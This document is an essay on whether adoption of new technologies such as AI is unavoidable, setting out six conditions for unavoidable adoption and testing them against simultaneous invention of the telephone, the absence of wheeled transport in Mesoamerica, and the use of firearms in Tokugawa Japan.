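# Technological inevitability: what would have to be true for a new technology's adoption to be unavoidable

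## What it means to call adoption unavoidable

Technological inevitability is the idea that people will invent and adopt a new technology whatever anyone decides about it. People have held this view about the atomic bomb, and many now hold it about artificial intelligence (AI). If adoption is unavoidable, a government that bans the technology gives up the benefits without preventing its adoption, and an engineer who refuses to work on it only leaves the job to someone else. Otherwise, the people who build and buy the technology are making a choice, and others can ask them to choose differently.

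One of the plainest recent statements of this idea comes from Mechanize, a company that aims to automate every job in the economy. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that civilization will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order "regardless of what choices we make now". They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. People can slow the water with barriers, but it will still reach the valley floor.

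Calling a technology unavoidable can mean that someone will create it or that nearly everyone will use it. Most of the essay by Barnett and colleagues concerns whether someone will create AI agents that can replace workers. In places, though, they argue that any nation that declines to adopt AI will fall far behind the rest, which is a claim about widespread use. One could accept either claim and reject the other, so before asking whether adoption is unavoidable, it helps to specify what would have to happen, to whom, and by when.

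### What happens, to whom, and by when

A technology can exist for centuries before people make much use of it. *Do Machines Make History?* (Heilbroner, 1967) gives the example of the steam engine, which Hero of Alexandria devised in antiquity as an expensive toy. A useful engine at a tolerable price needs large iron cylinders, cast with some accuracy, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton still had trouble fitting piston to cylinder in the eighteenth century. Invention, first practical use and universal use are separate events with different causes, so evidence that the steam engine had to be invented is not by itself evidence that steam-powered mills had to follow.

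Whether adoption is unavoidable also depends on how narrowly the technology is described. "Motor transport" names a function that petrol, steam and electric vehicles can all perform, while "the petrol car" names one version. The function might be unavoidable even if the version was a matter of accident or policy. In a 2025 interview with the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, Allan Dafoe, a social scientist and director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, gave an example from the historian Thomas Hughes. Britain at first got its electricity from small local systems, which Hughes thought better suited to the country's idea of democracy, and kept them until their cost became excessive and it turned to a national grid. Britain had electricity throughout, but for some decades it had a real choice about the kind of system that supplied it.

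Some choices of this sort are hard to reverse. An outcome shows *path dependence* when it depends on early events, even small ones, that later choices cannot easily undo. Dafoe suspects that people exaggerate how common this is in technology, because the path that won usually had a better balance of benefits and drawbacks all along. One has to check this case by case. Where path dependence does occur, two societies could adopt the same technology and end up with lastingly different versions. The blogger jodi7768, in *The inevitability fetish*, makes the more general point that we can know something is inevitable without knowing anything about the shape it will take.

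Calling adoption unavoidable can mean that someone will adopt the technology or that everyone must, and the probabilities of these two outcomes can differ greatly. Suppose that ten firms can each get a new machine, and that each independently has an even chance of deciding to use it. The chance that at least one firm uses it is 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or about 99.9%, while the chance that all ten use it is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%. These figures depend on the firms deciding independently. If all ten instead follow the ruling of a single regulator, who is as likely to forbid the machine as to require it, the chance that at least one firm adopts it drops to 50%.

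The remaining ambiguity, and probably the most harmful, is about time. Borretti (2026) objects in *On Inevitability* that "inevitable", with no time limit, covers the whole future of humanity, in which almost anything will happen. Even human extinction is inevitable in this sense, if only because of thermodynamics. People can then wrongly move from "this will happen some day" to "we may as well do it now", an inference nobody would accept about their own death. Borretti suggests "n-inevitable" instead, where n is a number of years. Someone might then claim that AI as capable as people is 5-inevitable and that AI far more capable than people is 10-inevitable. Borretti thinks such claims are false, but events could at least refute them.

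Delay also matters more when a claim of inevitability includes a date. Barnett and colleagues concede that bans can delay a technology but treat this as a minor point. However, a ban that delays a technology for sixty years has prevented its adoption within that period, and most of the adults who were alive when the ban began will have lived out their lives without the technology.

### Why "very likely" is weaker

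In the strong sense, a technology's adoption is *unavoidable* if people would still adopt it, on the stated scale and by the stated date, under any realistic change in who decides and what they want. Adoption would have to happen even with a different government in office, a different board running the company, or an inventor with different values.

An outcome can be very likely without meeting this standard. A given city will very likely light its streets tonight, but only because the people in charge want the lights on. The council could vote to leave them off. In the example of the ten firms, putting a determined opponent of the machine in charge of one firm lowers the chance that someone adopts it from 99.9% to 99.8%. Replacing the regulator with the same opponent lowers the chance from 50% to zero, and would lower it to zero even if the original regulator had been 99.9% likely to approve.

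Much depends on which changes count as "realistic". If any change counts, including every person on Earth resolving to abstain, then nothing people do is unavoidable. Borretti ends close to this position, contrasting human action with the sunrise and the orbits of the planets. If no change counts, then everything that happens was unavoidable, and calling a technology's adoption unavoidable adds no information. A useful standard lies somewhere between, and would include different people in office, different but recognisable values, and laws and treaties of a kind that states have managed before. Its boundaries are vague, and people who disagree about inevitability are often disagreeing about where they lie, for instance about whether a treaty between rivals is a serious possibility.

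The range of realistic changes may also shift over time. In a reply to the Mechanize essay on the forum LessWrong, Kulveit grants that humanity is not currently a very coordinated agent, but sees a trend towards more deliberate action at large scales. If that is right, a change that is unrealistic for this generation might be realistic for a later one, and the same technology could stop being unavoidable.

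### Technological determinism

These claims are related to what scholars call *technological determinism*, a family of views that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Its best-known line comes from Karl Marx, who wrote in 1847 that the hand-mill gives us a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill a society of industrial capitalists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* notes that scholars still debate whether Marx meant that technology determines the social order.

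Starting from Marx's line, Heilbroner asks whether technologies arrive in a fixed order and whether a given technology imposes a given form of society. He answers the first question with a cautious yes. Nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500 or trying to get power from the atom in 1700, and a society needs the knowledge, skilled trades and accumulated capital of one stage before it can build the next. On the second question, he adopts what William James called a "soft determinism". A steam-powered factory needs workers who keep to a strict timetable and managers to supervise them, but the Soviet Union ran such factories and called itself socialist.

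Neither answer shows that adoption is unavoidable. By Heilbroner's own account, the fixed order holds for societies already interested in developing and applying such technology. We can know that a house's first floor must be built before its second without knowing whether anyone will build the house.

In their introduction to *Does Technology Drive History?* (Smith, 1994), a collection that reprints Heilbroner's essay, Smith and Leo Marx distinguish hard determinism from soft. As Conley summarises them in *Technological Determinism (MSTU 4020; Week 2)*, the hard version holds that technical advance itself has the power to change society, while the soft version treats technology as one cause among social, economic, political and cultural ones. According to the description of Smith's collection, historians who look closely at where technologies come from mostly reject the idea that technology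 is autonomous, and regard technologies as social products that democracies can control. Dafoe partly explains why others disagree. Scholars who study individual people's decisions tend to find choice, while those who study trends over centuries tend to find something closer to necessity. Both may be right about the scale they study.

MacIntyre (2015), in *Material Culture and Technological Determinism*, divides technological determinism differently, into two theses that a person could hold separately. The *inexorability thesis* is that technology changes by an evolutionary process, in which useful variants persist and others disappear without anyone directing the process. The *autonomy thesis* is that basic capacities of human thought and action developed through our interaction with tools and other artifacts. MacIntyre chooses "inexorable" to avoid "inevitable". Bruce Bimber had earlier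 defined determinism as the view that past technology and the laws of nature leave only one possible future course of social change, which MacIntyre finds so strong that perhaps nobody has ever held it. An inexorable process, by contrast, may take different courses in different societies.

MacIntyre uses the example of a footpath. People walk on it because it is there, and their walking keeps it there, though they intend only to get to the other side. A technology might similarly spread without anyone deciding that it should. But someone could still put a fence across the path. Whether adoption is unavoidable depends on when attempts to block it fail, and identifying those cases requires more specific conditions than either thesis provides.

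### Six conditions

Six conditions bear on whether people could keep a technology out:

1. *Availability*: many independent groups can invent, build or obtain the technology.
2. *Performance advantage without a close substitute*: the technology does a job much better than the best alternative, before counting costs, and no other technology does nearly the same job at nearly the same cost.
3. *Cost-adjusted superiority*: it is still the better choice after counting price, running costs, switching costs and the cost of failures.
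4. *Competitive pressure*: those who do not adopt lose ground to those who do, until they copy them, shrink or give way to them.
5. *Quick payoff*: the advantage arrives before rivals can organise restraint.
6. *Failure of coordination*: rivals have no working arrangement by which they abstain together and can tell whether the others are keeping to it.

This list combines points that several writers made for different purposes, sometimes while attacking the idea of inevitability.

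The availability condition comes from Dafoe's remarks about the history of AI. He argues that once computing power is cheap enough, any doctoral student can run the relevant experiments, so if one researcher misses a breakthrough, another will probably make it soon. Borretti uses the same condition to question inevitability, asking how something can be inevitable when so few organisations can do it. Availability can also grow after a technology exists. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption by classing it as a munition, and Barnett and colleagues report that the attempt collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet.

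The condition about substitutes also comes from Barnett and colleagues, who say a technology is easy to constrain when something else works about as well for nearly the same price. The real test of human control is therefore a technology that does what nothing else can. This test is hard to apply to a *general-purpose technology*, one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) list the steam engine, electricity and the computer as examples. A society might find a decent substitute for one use after another of such a technology without finding one for the whole. Gas works instead of electricity for cooking, and it once lit the streets, but it cannot run a telephone exchange.

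Heilbroner's point is that a technology's superiority depends on its costs as well as its performance. Few producers adopt labour-saving machinery where labour is abundant and cheap, and mass production offers little advantage without a mass market. The same machine may perform identically in two countries but save money in only one, because wages differ.

In Dafoe's own theory, which centres on competitive pressure, technology only opens a door, and military and economic competition "forces us through". In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad make the related claim that states adopt new technology to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion by other states.

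Barnett and colleagues also use the idea of a quick payoff to explain why they don't count the absence of human cloning against their view. The idea bears on an older problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, society could still redirect it but cannot foresee its effects. Later the effects are clear, but the technology is part of daily life and investors have an interest in keeping it there. The sooner the benefits arrive, the less time society has to act after it understands the effects and before the technology becomes too entrenched to redirect.

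As for coordination, Heilbroner thought technological determinism was a problem of a particular historical period, in which the means of controlling technology were "still rudimentary", so the problem could go away. According to MacIntyre, Bimber makes a similar point against writers who attribute technology's power over society to a norm of efficiency, which a society could abandon if everyone agreed to. Getting everyone to agree is difficult, and Borretti and Kulveit are more hopeful about it than Barnett and colleagues are.

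### How the conditions fit together

Which of these six conditions a technology must meet depends on the claim. For the modest claim that someone will adopt it, it may be enough for the technology to be available and better than the alternatives after accounting for its costs, so long as no arrangement binds all the possible adopters. Competition isn't necessary, because among many independent groups, at least one will probably find the technology worth having.

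The claim that everyone must adopt also requires competitive pressure. Without it, people who dislike the technology can refuse it and lose only its benefits. Four conditions together might suffice for this stronger claim. Availability makes it very hard to prevent a first adopter. Cost-adjusted superiority means that the first adopter gains, competitive pressure turns that gain into a loss for the rest, and the failure of coordination prevents the rest from holding out together. If all four hold, it's hard to see how a change of leaders or values could keep the technology out for good, since a leader who refuses it loses ground to one who adopts it. There may be exceptions, such as a group so sheltered that the pressure takes generations to reach it.

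The other two conditions matter mostly through their effect on these four. A large performance advantage can give a technology cost-adjusted superiority, but so can a low price, as with a slightly worse tool at a tenth of the price. If a close substitute exists, competition still forces people to get the job done, but they can choose how. A quick payoff is one reason coordination fails, but where rivals cooperate very badly anyway, a slow payoff is enough, given time. A claim that adoption will be unavoidable by a near date does need a quick payoff, because an advantage that takes eighty years to appear can hardly force anyone to adopt the technology within ten.

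Competitive pressure can even lead rivals to adopt a technology that leaves them all worse off. Suppose that two neighbouring shops each earn 100 a week, and that an electric sign costs 5 a week and draws 20 a week of profit away from the shop next door. If one shop puts up a sign, it earns 115 and its neighbour earns 80. If both do, the signs cancel out and each earns 95. A shop earns more with a sign whether its neighbour has none (115 against 100) or has one (95 against 80), so both put up signs and end up poorer. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The sign passes the test of cost-adjusted superiority for each shop, because the calculation includes the profit lost by falling behind, even though the signs are a pure waste for the two shops together. An agreement to have no signs, which either owner could easily check, would leave them both with 100.

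Availability is harder to replace. If only one group controls a technology, everyone else may still be at a competitive disadvantage once that group starts using it. But adoption depends on that group's decision, and other people in the same position might decide against it, so adoption is avoidable however large the advantage.

The conditions for unavoidable adoption explain nothing if they are inferred from the adoption itself. A person who infers that a technology was superior because it spread, and then explains the spread by its superiority, is reasoning in a circle. Heilbroner knew that arguments about technical sequences can be accused of *post hoc ergo propter hoc*, treating what came later as an effect of what came earlier. He quotes S. C. Gilfillan's complaint that engineers who said the typewriter brought women into office work forgot Japan, where women worked in offices with practically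 no help from typewriters.

In Heilbroner's account, the system of interchangeable parts appeared in France and then independently in England, but caught on in neither country for lack of government interest or market demand. It succeeded in the United States, which had government support, expensive labour and no tradition of guilds. Differences in wages begin to explain why the system failed in France, which its superiority alone cannot, and they could have been checked beforehand.

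The other conditions need to be examined in the same way. One can count the groups that have the money and skill to build a technology, compare its cost per unit of work with that of the next best method, and ask how much trade or territory non-adopters are already losing and how many years will pass before the first returns. Anyone who defends inevitability by saying "not yet" about every unadopted technology should have to give a year by which it will be adopted. Coordination is the hardest of the six conditions to judge in advance, because most agreements look fragile until they have lasted a while, but one can still count the parties and ask how they would detect cheating.

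## The telephone and the evidence from simultaneous invention

Several inventors often arrive at the same thing at about the same time, and people who believe that technology is inevitable count this among their best evidence. The usual example is the telephone. On 14 February 1876 the US Patent Office received two descriptions of a device for sending speech along a wire. One was a patent application from Alexander Graham Bell, a 28-year-old teacher of the deaf. The other came from Elisha Gray, a professional inventor of telegraph equipment. It was a caveat, a notice that he was still working on an invention and meant to patent it. In it, Gray promised "actual conversations" between people a long way apart. In both designs the voice moved a diaphragm, which varied the resistance in a battery circuit and so reproduced the sound at the other end.

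*Two Paths to the Telephone* (Hounshell, 1981) explains how Bell and Gray, working separately, reached the telephone at nearly the same time. Both set out to send many telegraph messages along one wire, not to build a telephone. Western Union, the dominant telegraph company, had adopted a system that sent two in 1872, and anyone who could send many more stood to get rich. Bell and Gray both tried giving each message its own musical tone. A wire that carries many tones at once can in principle carry a voice, so this work led both men towards the telephone. The shared filing date adds very little to the evidence, because Gray's work would still have been good evidence that the telephone did not depend on Bell if he had filed six months later.

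Gray was an imperfect stand-in for Bell. Bell heard about Gray's experiments in the spring of 1874 and sped up his own, so the two efforts were not fully independent. By January 1875 Gray had concluded that a simple device could transmit speech, but he put the idea aside because a better telegraph looked more profitable. In 1876 his lawyer and his financial backer advised him not to contest Bell's application, and he followed their advice. Without Bell, Gray might have taken years longer to develop the telephone.

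Historians also dispute what happened at the Patent Office. According to Hearing Health Matters' *The Graying of Bell's Telephone Patent*, both papers arrived by hand before noon, and the clerks normally recorded hand-delivered papers last, so their log doesn't reliably show which came first. Some historians suspect that Bell's side learned what was in the caveat and used it. If they are right, the two documents are less independent than they look, although Gray's own work would still show that someone other than Bell could have designed a telephone.

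Johann Reis, a German schoolmaster, had built an earlier telephone in 1861 to reproduce music and speech. A telegraph journal called it a curiosity, and one of Gray's patent attorneys called it "merely a toy". For the next fifteen years hardly anyone found a use for it.

### How common are multiples?

One famous coincidence cannot show how common simultaneous invention is. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. They compiled it from histories of science and mechanical invention, mostly covering the last few centuries. The list includes Bell and Gray for the telephone and Newton and Leibniz for calculus.

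The list has several weaknesses, some of which its compilers admitted. Most of the entries are scientific or mathematical results, and only thirteen are classed as mechanical inventions, such as the sewing machine and the reaper. In some cases, including the telescope and the steamboat, the rival claims were still in dispute. In others, one person's version was much more complete than the other's. The list also pairs Archimedes with Simon Stevin for the principle of hydrostatics, though they lived more than eighteen centuries apart, and a gap that long gives little support to the idea that progress keeps to a schedule.

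The sociologist Robert Merton later studied more than 260 of these "multiples" and concluded that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", including those that seem to have only one discoverer (1961, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). He thought single discoveries were the ones that needed a special explanation. One of his reasons was that other scientists later repeated many discoveries Henry Cavendish had made but never published. Merton still left room for genius, because he thought a great scientist does what would otherwise take a considerable number of lesser ones.

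Merton's claim is hard to test. Once a discovery is widely known, nobody has a reason to make it again, so we would see many single discoveries even if he were right, and no number of them could count against him. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) argued more cautiously that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge exists and enough people are working on the problem, but that nobody knew how many people were enough. Histories record those who succeeded and usually leave out those who tried and failed. Merton warned that if funders supported only one or two teams, a discovery might be anything but inevitable, at least for a time.

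To find out how common multiples are, one needs to count the discoveries that had only one discoverer as well. The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews several attempts to do this:

- In 1966 Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics and found that 63% had been beaten to a result at least once in their careers. About 1.2% had already been beaten on their current project. If they were on average halfway through, the risk for a whole project was about 2.5%.
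- Hill and Stein used a database to which structural biologists submit protein structures, usually in confidence, before publication. This let them see when two teams were working on the same thing without knowing it. Between 1999 and 2017 it happened for 2.9% of proteins.
- Painter and colleagues looked for technical words new to the field of evolutionary medicine. Of 3,488 that lasted, 197, or 5.6%, appeared in more than one paper in the year they arrived. Clancy thinks this is too high, because one author may have written several of the papers.
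- Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected 1,329 decisions in disputes over who had invented something first, which the US Patent Office issued between 1998 and 2014. Clancy compares these with about 6.3 million successful applications, which gives a rate of 0.02%.

These rates are far lower than Merton's claim would suggest. Clancy also works out what they might mean for an idea whose discoverer gives up. If the chance that someone else publishes it is 2% a year, the chance that nobody has done so after twenty years is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. At 3% a year, it is about 54%. So a typical paper may well have no replacement for decades. The calculation assumes that the yearly chance stays the same, but later discoveries could raise it by making the missing idea easier to find, or lower it by drawing people away.

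However, the typical paper is not very important, and important problems attract more people. In Hill and Stein's data, the most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy supposes, only as an illustration, that an important idea has a 10% chance of being rediscovered each year. The chance that it would still be missing after twenty years would then fall to about 12%.

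In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, a later count limited to major inventions, Brian Potter (2025) took about 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from a Wikipedia timeline and found rival efforts for 105 of them, or 55%. In 72 cases, or 38%, more than one effort succeeded or nearly did. Seven men in four countries independently discovered stainless steel, and inventors in England and Scotland made more than thirty attempts at a mechanical reaper before Cyrus McCormick's worked in 1831.

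Potter's broader figure is generous, since it includes a 1926 patent for a transistor that its inventor almost certainly could not have built with the materials of the time. Potter tried to leave out copies, such as the vulcanized rubber Thomas Hancock developed after studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's, but it is often impossible to tell who had heard of whom. But the narrower figure probably understates how replaceable inventors are, because some rivals must have stopped work when they heard that somebody else had succeeded.

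Together, these studies support the availability condition well for important inventions that many people can see are worth having. Blocking one inventor will rarely block such an invention. The case is weaker for ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, and for projects so expensive that only a few groups can attempt them. Clancy (2022) reaches a similar view in *Are Technologies Inevitable?* He thinks chance and policy strongly affect the timing, order and details of new technologies, but that the major ones tend to turn up eventually.

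### The tech tree and isolated societies

Inventors also converge because they build from the same parts. People often picture this as a *tech tree*, a diagram in which each technology makes later ones possible. The idea comes from Civilization, a 1980 board game, and Sid Meier's 1991 video game on the same theme. In the magazine Asterisk, the writer Étienne Fortier-Dubois describes his tech tree of real history, which has more than 1,550 technologies and 1,700 connections. In their essay for Mechanize, Barnett and colleagues argue that people discover the tech tree rather than create it.

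But a connection in the tree only means that one invention drew on another, not that the second had to follow or that it followed soon. An hourglass needs blown glass, which people in the Middle East were making about 2,000 years ago. The earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338, a few decades after Europeans built fully mechanical clocks. The tree also mostly shows first inventions, so it contains little about how widely people used them.

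A tree drawn from our own history also cannot show whether a different history would have produced the same tree. Kevin Kelly points out in *Progression of the Inevitable* that proving this would require running history more than once. The closest available substitute is to compare societies that had little contact with each other.

Wars have separated scientists for years or decades at a time. Clancy describes a study by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, which found that scientists' citations of recent work from the enemy side fell by 85% during the First World War. The titles of papers from the two sides also grew less alike each year, which suggests that the scientists were drifting towards different problems. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole areas that Americans had barely explored. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years,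 and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer, before he learned that Soviet researchers had already done a great deal of work on it.

Barnett and colleagues rely on a much longer separation, between the peoples of the Americas and those of Europe, who had been developing apart for over 10,000 years when Hernán Cortés arrived in Mexico in 1519. Yet the Aztecs, like the Spanish, had irrigated fields, cities laid out on grids, dyed cotton cloth, currency and tax collectors. In one way this is better evidence than the telephone, because Bell and Gray had the same industry, the same customers and much of the same physics, while the Aztecs and the Spanish shared none of these.

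The sample is still small. Most societies got most of their technology from their neighbours, so independent cases are rare. Fortier-Dubois counts only three or four independent inventions of writing. A list of similarities also leaves out the differences. The people of Cahokia, for example, built a large, hierarchical society in North America without writing.

### The wheel in Mesoamerica

The best-known difference concerns the wheel. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, Luke Drago points out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. Other peoples of Mesoamerica, the region covering much of Mexico and Central America, had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels either. They did have roads, including raised limestone causeways built by the Maya, which were often ten to twelve feet wide. One from the city of Cobá ran almost straight for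 over sixty miles.

A determinist can reply that a wheel is of little use without an animal to pull the cart, and that Mesoamerica had no horses or oxen. Much of the land was also steep or thickly forested. On this view, anyone in the Aztecs' position would have done the same, and the Aztecs would have built carts if they'd had the animals.

Drago answers that people can push a wheelbarrow or pull a handcart themselves, which should have appealed to a society that used slaves to carry its goods. He adds that the Incas had llamas, which can pull carts, but used them only as pack animals.

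The llamas are weaker evidence for his case than the handcarts. The Incas, who had llamas, lived thousands of kilometres from the Aztecs, who had the wheel, and there is no sign that the Incas knew of it. Neither society therefore had the chance to reject llama-drawn carts. A llama that can pull a cart on level ground may also be more useful carrying a pack in the mountains.

Handcarts are a better test, because the Aztecs had everything they needed to make them. But a handcart also has to be worth using. Suppose one person with a cart can move as much as three porters on a paved road, but only a fifth of a trade route is paved. Three porters still have to carry the goods over the rest, so the cart saves little labour. Carts might save more inside a city or along a causeway. The lack of carts isn't enough to show that they weren't worth having, which would require comparing carts with porters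 for particular routes and loads.

Even if the determinist is right about the costs, this reply means giving up part of the original claim. If carts were absent because they lacked cost-adjusted superiority, then inventing the wheel was not enough to make people use it. Drago also anticipates the objection that Mexico eventually got wheeled transport, an objection he regards as unfalsifiable. It also proves less than it seems to, because the carts came from outside. Their arrival is evidence that technologies spread between societies, but not of what the Aztecs would have done if nobody had come.

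### Do premodern cases count?

One could also defend inevitability by setting such cases aside, arguing that premodern societies were not properly technological. *No True Scotland* (Maas, 2026) examines this argument, considering five ways of deciding which civilizations should count and finding problems with all of them.

If we define a civilization as a society with monumental buildings, roads and a standing army, it is circular to conclude that all civilizations develop these things. If the definition requires a society to leave great art behind, it favours people who built in stone. In the second century the Kushan built wooden towers at least 400 feet tall at what is now Peshawar, but lightning eventually burned them down. Judging societies by how well they treated their people would exclude many inventive but oppressive ones. Judging them by how long they lasted would count against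 some states with advanced technology that fell to rivals who lacked it.

Maas takes most seriously the idea that only societies on the way to the Industrial Revolution are relevant. Heilbroner argued that capitalism acts on technology like a force field, which makes technology's path easier to explain in nineteenth-century America than in ancient China. Maas replies that historians disagree about what caused the Industrial Revolution. Which earlier societies are relevant depends on whether the cause was coal, printing, a large population or a culture of improvement. Maas therefore proposes including premodern cases of both convergence and divergence, while accepting that recent societies more like our own may teach us more.

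This seems right, at least as a rule of consistency. Anyone who cites the Aztecs' street grids as evidence of convergence has to accept their lack of carts as evidence too. But Heilbroner's point affects what the case can show, because if Aztec carriers faced little competitive pressure, they could have ignored a better method for a long time. The wheel would then be a good guide to what can happen without strong competition, but not to what happens under it. Mesoamerican toymakers already had the wheel, so stopping an inventor could not have kept it out of the region, yet porters went on carrying the goods.

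## Firearms in Japan and the pressure of military competition

Aztec porters may have faced too little competition for a better method to displace them. In Japan, military competition was fierce in the sixteenth century, nearly absent for most of the next 250 years, and fierce again after 1853. Japanese craftsmen could make guns for almost all of that time, so Japanese firearms are a good case for separating the effect of competitive pressure from that of availability.

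### Guns among warring lords

In 1543 a storm drove a ship carrying Portuguese traders to Tanegashima, an island in southern Japan. MLIT's *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a text from the Japanese ministry responsible for tourism, recounts what followed. The island's lord, Tokitaka, watched the traders demonstrate their matchlock muskets, which are fired with a burning cord. He bought two and ordered a local swordsmith to copy them. Some historians think traders and pirates had already brought similar guns from South-East Asia. Either way, gunsmiths in three other places were making matchlocks by 1545. When Japanese armies invaded Korea in 1592, firearm units made up about 30% of their forces.

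The customers for firearms in Japan were the daimyo, regional lords who had been fighting one another since the late fifteenth century. Morillo (1995), in *Guns and Government*, treats them as rulers of independent states competing for survival, and notes that the number of these states fell steadily between 1477 and 1577. A lord who ignored a useful weapon risked losing his lands to a rival who adopted it.

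Morillo uses Japan to test whether guns caused the changes that historians have often credited to them in Europe. Between about 1450 and 1800, massed European infantry displaced armoured cavalry, armies grew, and governments became more efficient in order to pay for them. The historian Geoffrey Parker argues that gunpowder drove these changes, but guns and strong governments developed together in Europe over centuries, so it is hard to tell which caused which. Japan went through a similar transformation, and its guns have a clear starting date of 1543. If guns were the cause, the other changes should have come after that date, and probably decades after, because guns played little part in battle at first. Morillo concludes that stronger government came first.

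His explanation starts with the need for infantry to hold together. Horses will not charge into a solid mass of men, so cavalry succeeds only if some of the men panic and run. Each soldier has to trust his neighbour to stay, which usually takes drill, and drill takes a ruler rich enough to support the men while they practise. A daimyo whose government could do this could raise good infantry and then give them guns, while a lord without such a government would have gained much less from buying guns.

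If Morillo is right, the wars of this period favoured a whole way of organising an army, and guns spread as one part of it. This is only one comparison, and Japan differed from Europe in more than when guns arrived. Still, it counts against treating the weapon as an independent force. *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019) argues that military historians can fall into this habit without noticing.

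### Did Japan give up the gun?

Tokugawa Ieyasu defeated his main rivals at Sekigahara in 1600, and his family ruled as shoguns, or military rulers, from 1603 to 1868. After the shogunate put down an uprising in 1637–38, Japan had no serious civil war and fought no foreign wars for more than two centuries. From the 1630s the shogunate banned Japanese ships from travelling abroad and let only Dutch and Chinese ships into Nagasaki, the one major port still open to foreign trade.

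Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, made this period famous with his 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun*. Kirkus Reviews (1979) summarised his account: guns had prevailed over swords by 1575 and Japanese weapons were arguably ahead of Europe's, yet after 1637 the Japanese turned away from guns for over 200 years. Perrin took this as proof that people can control technology, and he recommended Japan's "historical experiment" as a model for controlling nuclear weapons (passage reproduced by the Nippon Foundation). *A giant step back* (1979), a review in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, doubted that an oddity from a long peace in a closed, feudal country could prove so much.

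Historians of Japan have a more basic objection, that the Japanese kept their guns. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) brings together their evidence. In 1687 villagers in the domain of Matsumoto had more than 1,000 guns, while the domain's warriors had only 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. The "sword hunt" of 1588 was mostly about who could carry swords, though writers who rely on Perrin often describe it as a general disarmament. After the uprising of 1637–38 one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, and his successor gave them back. Villagers used guns for hunting and to keep boar and deer off their crops. One modern estimate is that Japan had 150,000 to 200,000 guns throughout the Tokugawa period.

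The main change was in how people used guns. Galindo García (2026), in *Tools and regalia*, describes how guns came to serve as anything from tools to regalia, depending on the owner. Lords paraded them on official journeys, and the shoguns began each year with a ceremonial salvo. Production peaked during the peace, as demand from farmers and hunters grew. The gunsmiths of Sakai made 3,883 guns in 1653, nearly forty years after the last great siege. By about 1700 they made no more than 500 a year.

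The shogunate guarded against the use of guns in rebellion. It told the gunsmiths of Nagahama, a leading centre, to inform the authorities before selling any guns. Later it paid them even if they made none, so that they would not need unauthorised customers. Daimyo had to spend long periods in Edo, now Tokyo, and keep their wives and heirs there, in effect as hostages. This was coordination by force, in which the lords held back from an arms race because one of them, the shogun, could watch and punish the rest.

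According to Enomoto, lords and villagers had a more informal arrangement not to use guns against each other. Villagers who brought guns to a protest fired them only as signals, and lords feared losing their legitimacy if they shot at villagers.

Perrin was wrong about possession, but a narrower version of his claim holds. For two centuries the Japanese rarely used guns against each other and hardly improved them. From 1643 they knew about the flintlock, which uses a spark from a flint instead of a burning cord, and in 1721 a Dutch captain gave one to the shogun, but few people took an interest. This is evidence that a society can hold a weapon back. But the shogunate could do so only because it had power over all its likely rivals inside Japan and its foreign rivals were, for the time being, far away.

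### Dafoe's theory of military and economic competition

Dafoe's theory, which he calls *military-economic adaptationism*, is an attempt to explain when and why technology follows a fixed course. Like natural selection, it requires three conditions:

1. Groups differ in their technologies and in the institutions that go with them.
2. These differences last, because groups keep their own practices or copy those of others.
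3. The differences affect how well groups do in military and economic competition.

Where all three hold, practices that make a group strong become more common and those that weaken it become rarer. Dafoe treats this as a special case of a broader theory, *sociotechnical selectionism*, which doesn't specify what determines whether a practice survives. In a peaceful market, for instance, consumers' tastes might determine it.

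Dafoe's theory implies that a technology can spread even if nobody wants it for its own sake and everyone would be better off without it, like the signs outside the two neighbouring shops. Societies under the same pressure should become more alike in whatever affects their strength, such as armies and taxes, but can go on differing in things like religion or dress. The pressure should also ease when competition does, so Tokugawa Japan, which Perrin used as evidence against determinism, is roughly what the theory would predict.

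Selection can work in two ways. In selection between groups, strong groups conquer weak ones or take their land and trade, as the daimyo did to one another. In anticipatory or "vicarious" selection, leaders who foresee their group losing change its practices beforehand. Seeing another group lose is enough. When Britain defeated China in the First Opium War of 1839–42, Japanese leaders recognised the danger to themselves, though Britain had not attacked Japan. Anticipation can be much faster than conquest, but it depends on leaders judging correctly what makes a group strong.

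A simple calculation shows how much the strength of competition matters. Suppose 5 of 100 domains use guns, so the odds of a domain using them are 1 to 19, and conquest and imitation together raise these odds by 10% each period. For 95% of domains to use guns, the odds must reach 19 to 1, which is 361 times their starting value. This takes about 62 periods, since 1.1⁶² is about 368. If the odds double each period, it takes only 9, since 2⁹ is 512. With no competition, the share stays at 5% unless lords take up guns for some other reason, such as hunting.

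The odds apply to the domains as a group, and any one lord can still do as he likes. One might refuse guns because he thinks them dishonourable, and another might buy them for reasons unrelated to war. But lords who choose badly tend to lose their domains, so the trend over a century depends little on who the lords are. In Dafoe's account, this is how a large-scale pattern can be fixed even though individuals choose freely.

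The pattern depends on competition among many independent decision-makers, as well as on a large scale. Once the Tokugawa controlled the whole country, the role of guns in Japan again became largely a matter of policy. The competition that still mattered was between states, and Japan was only one of them.

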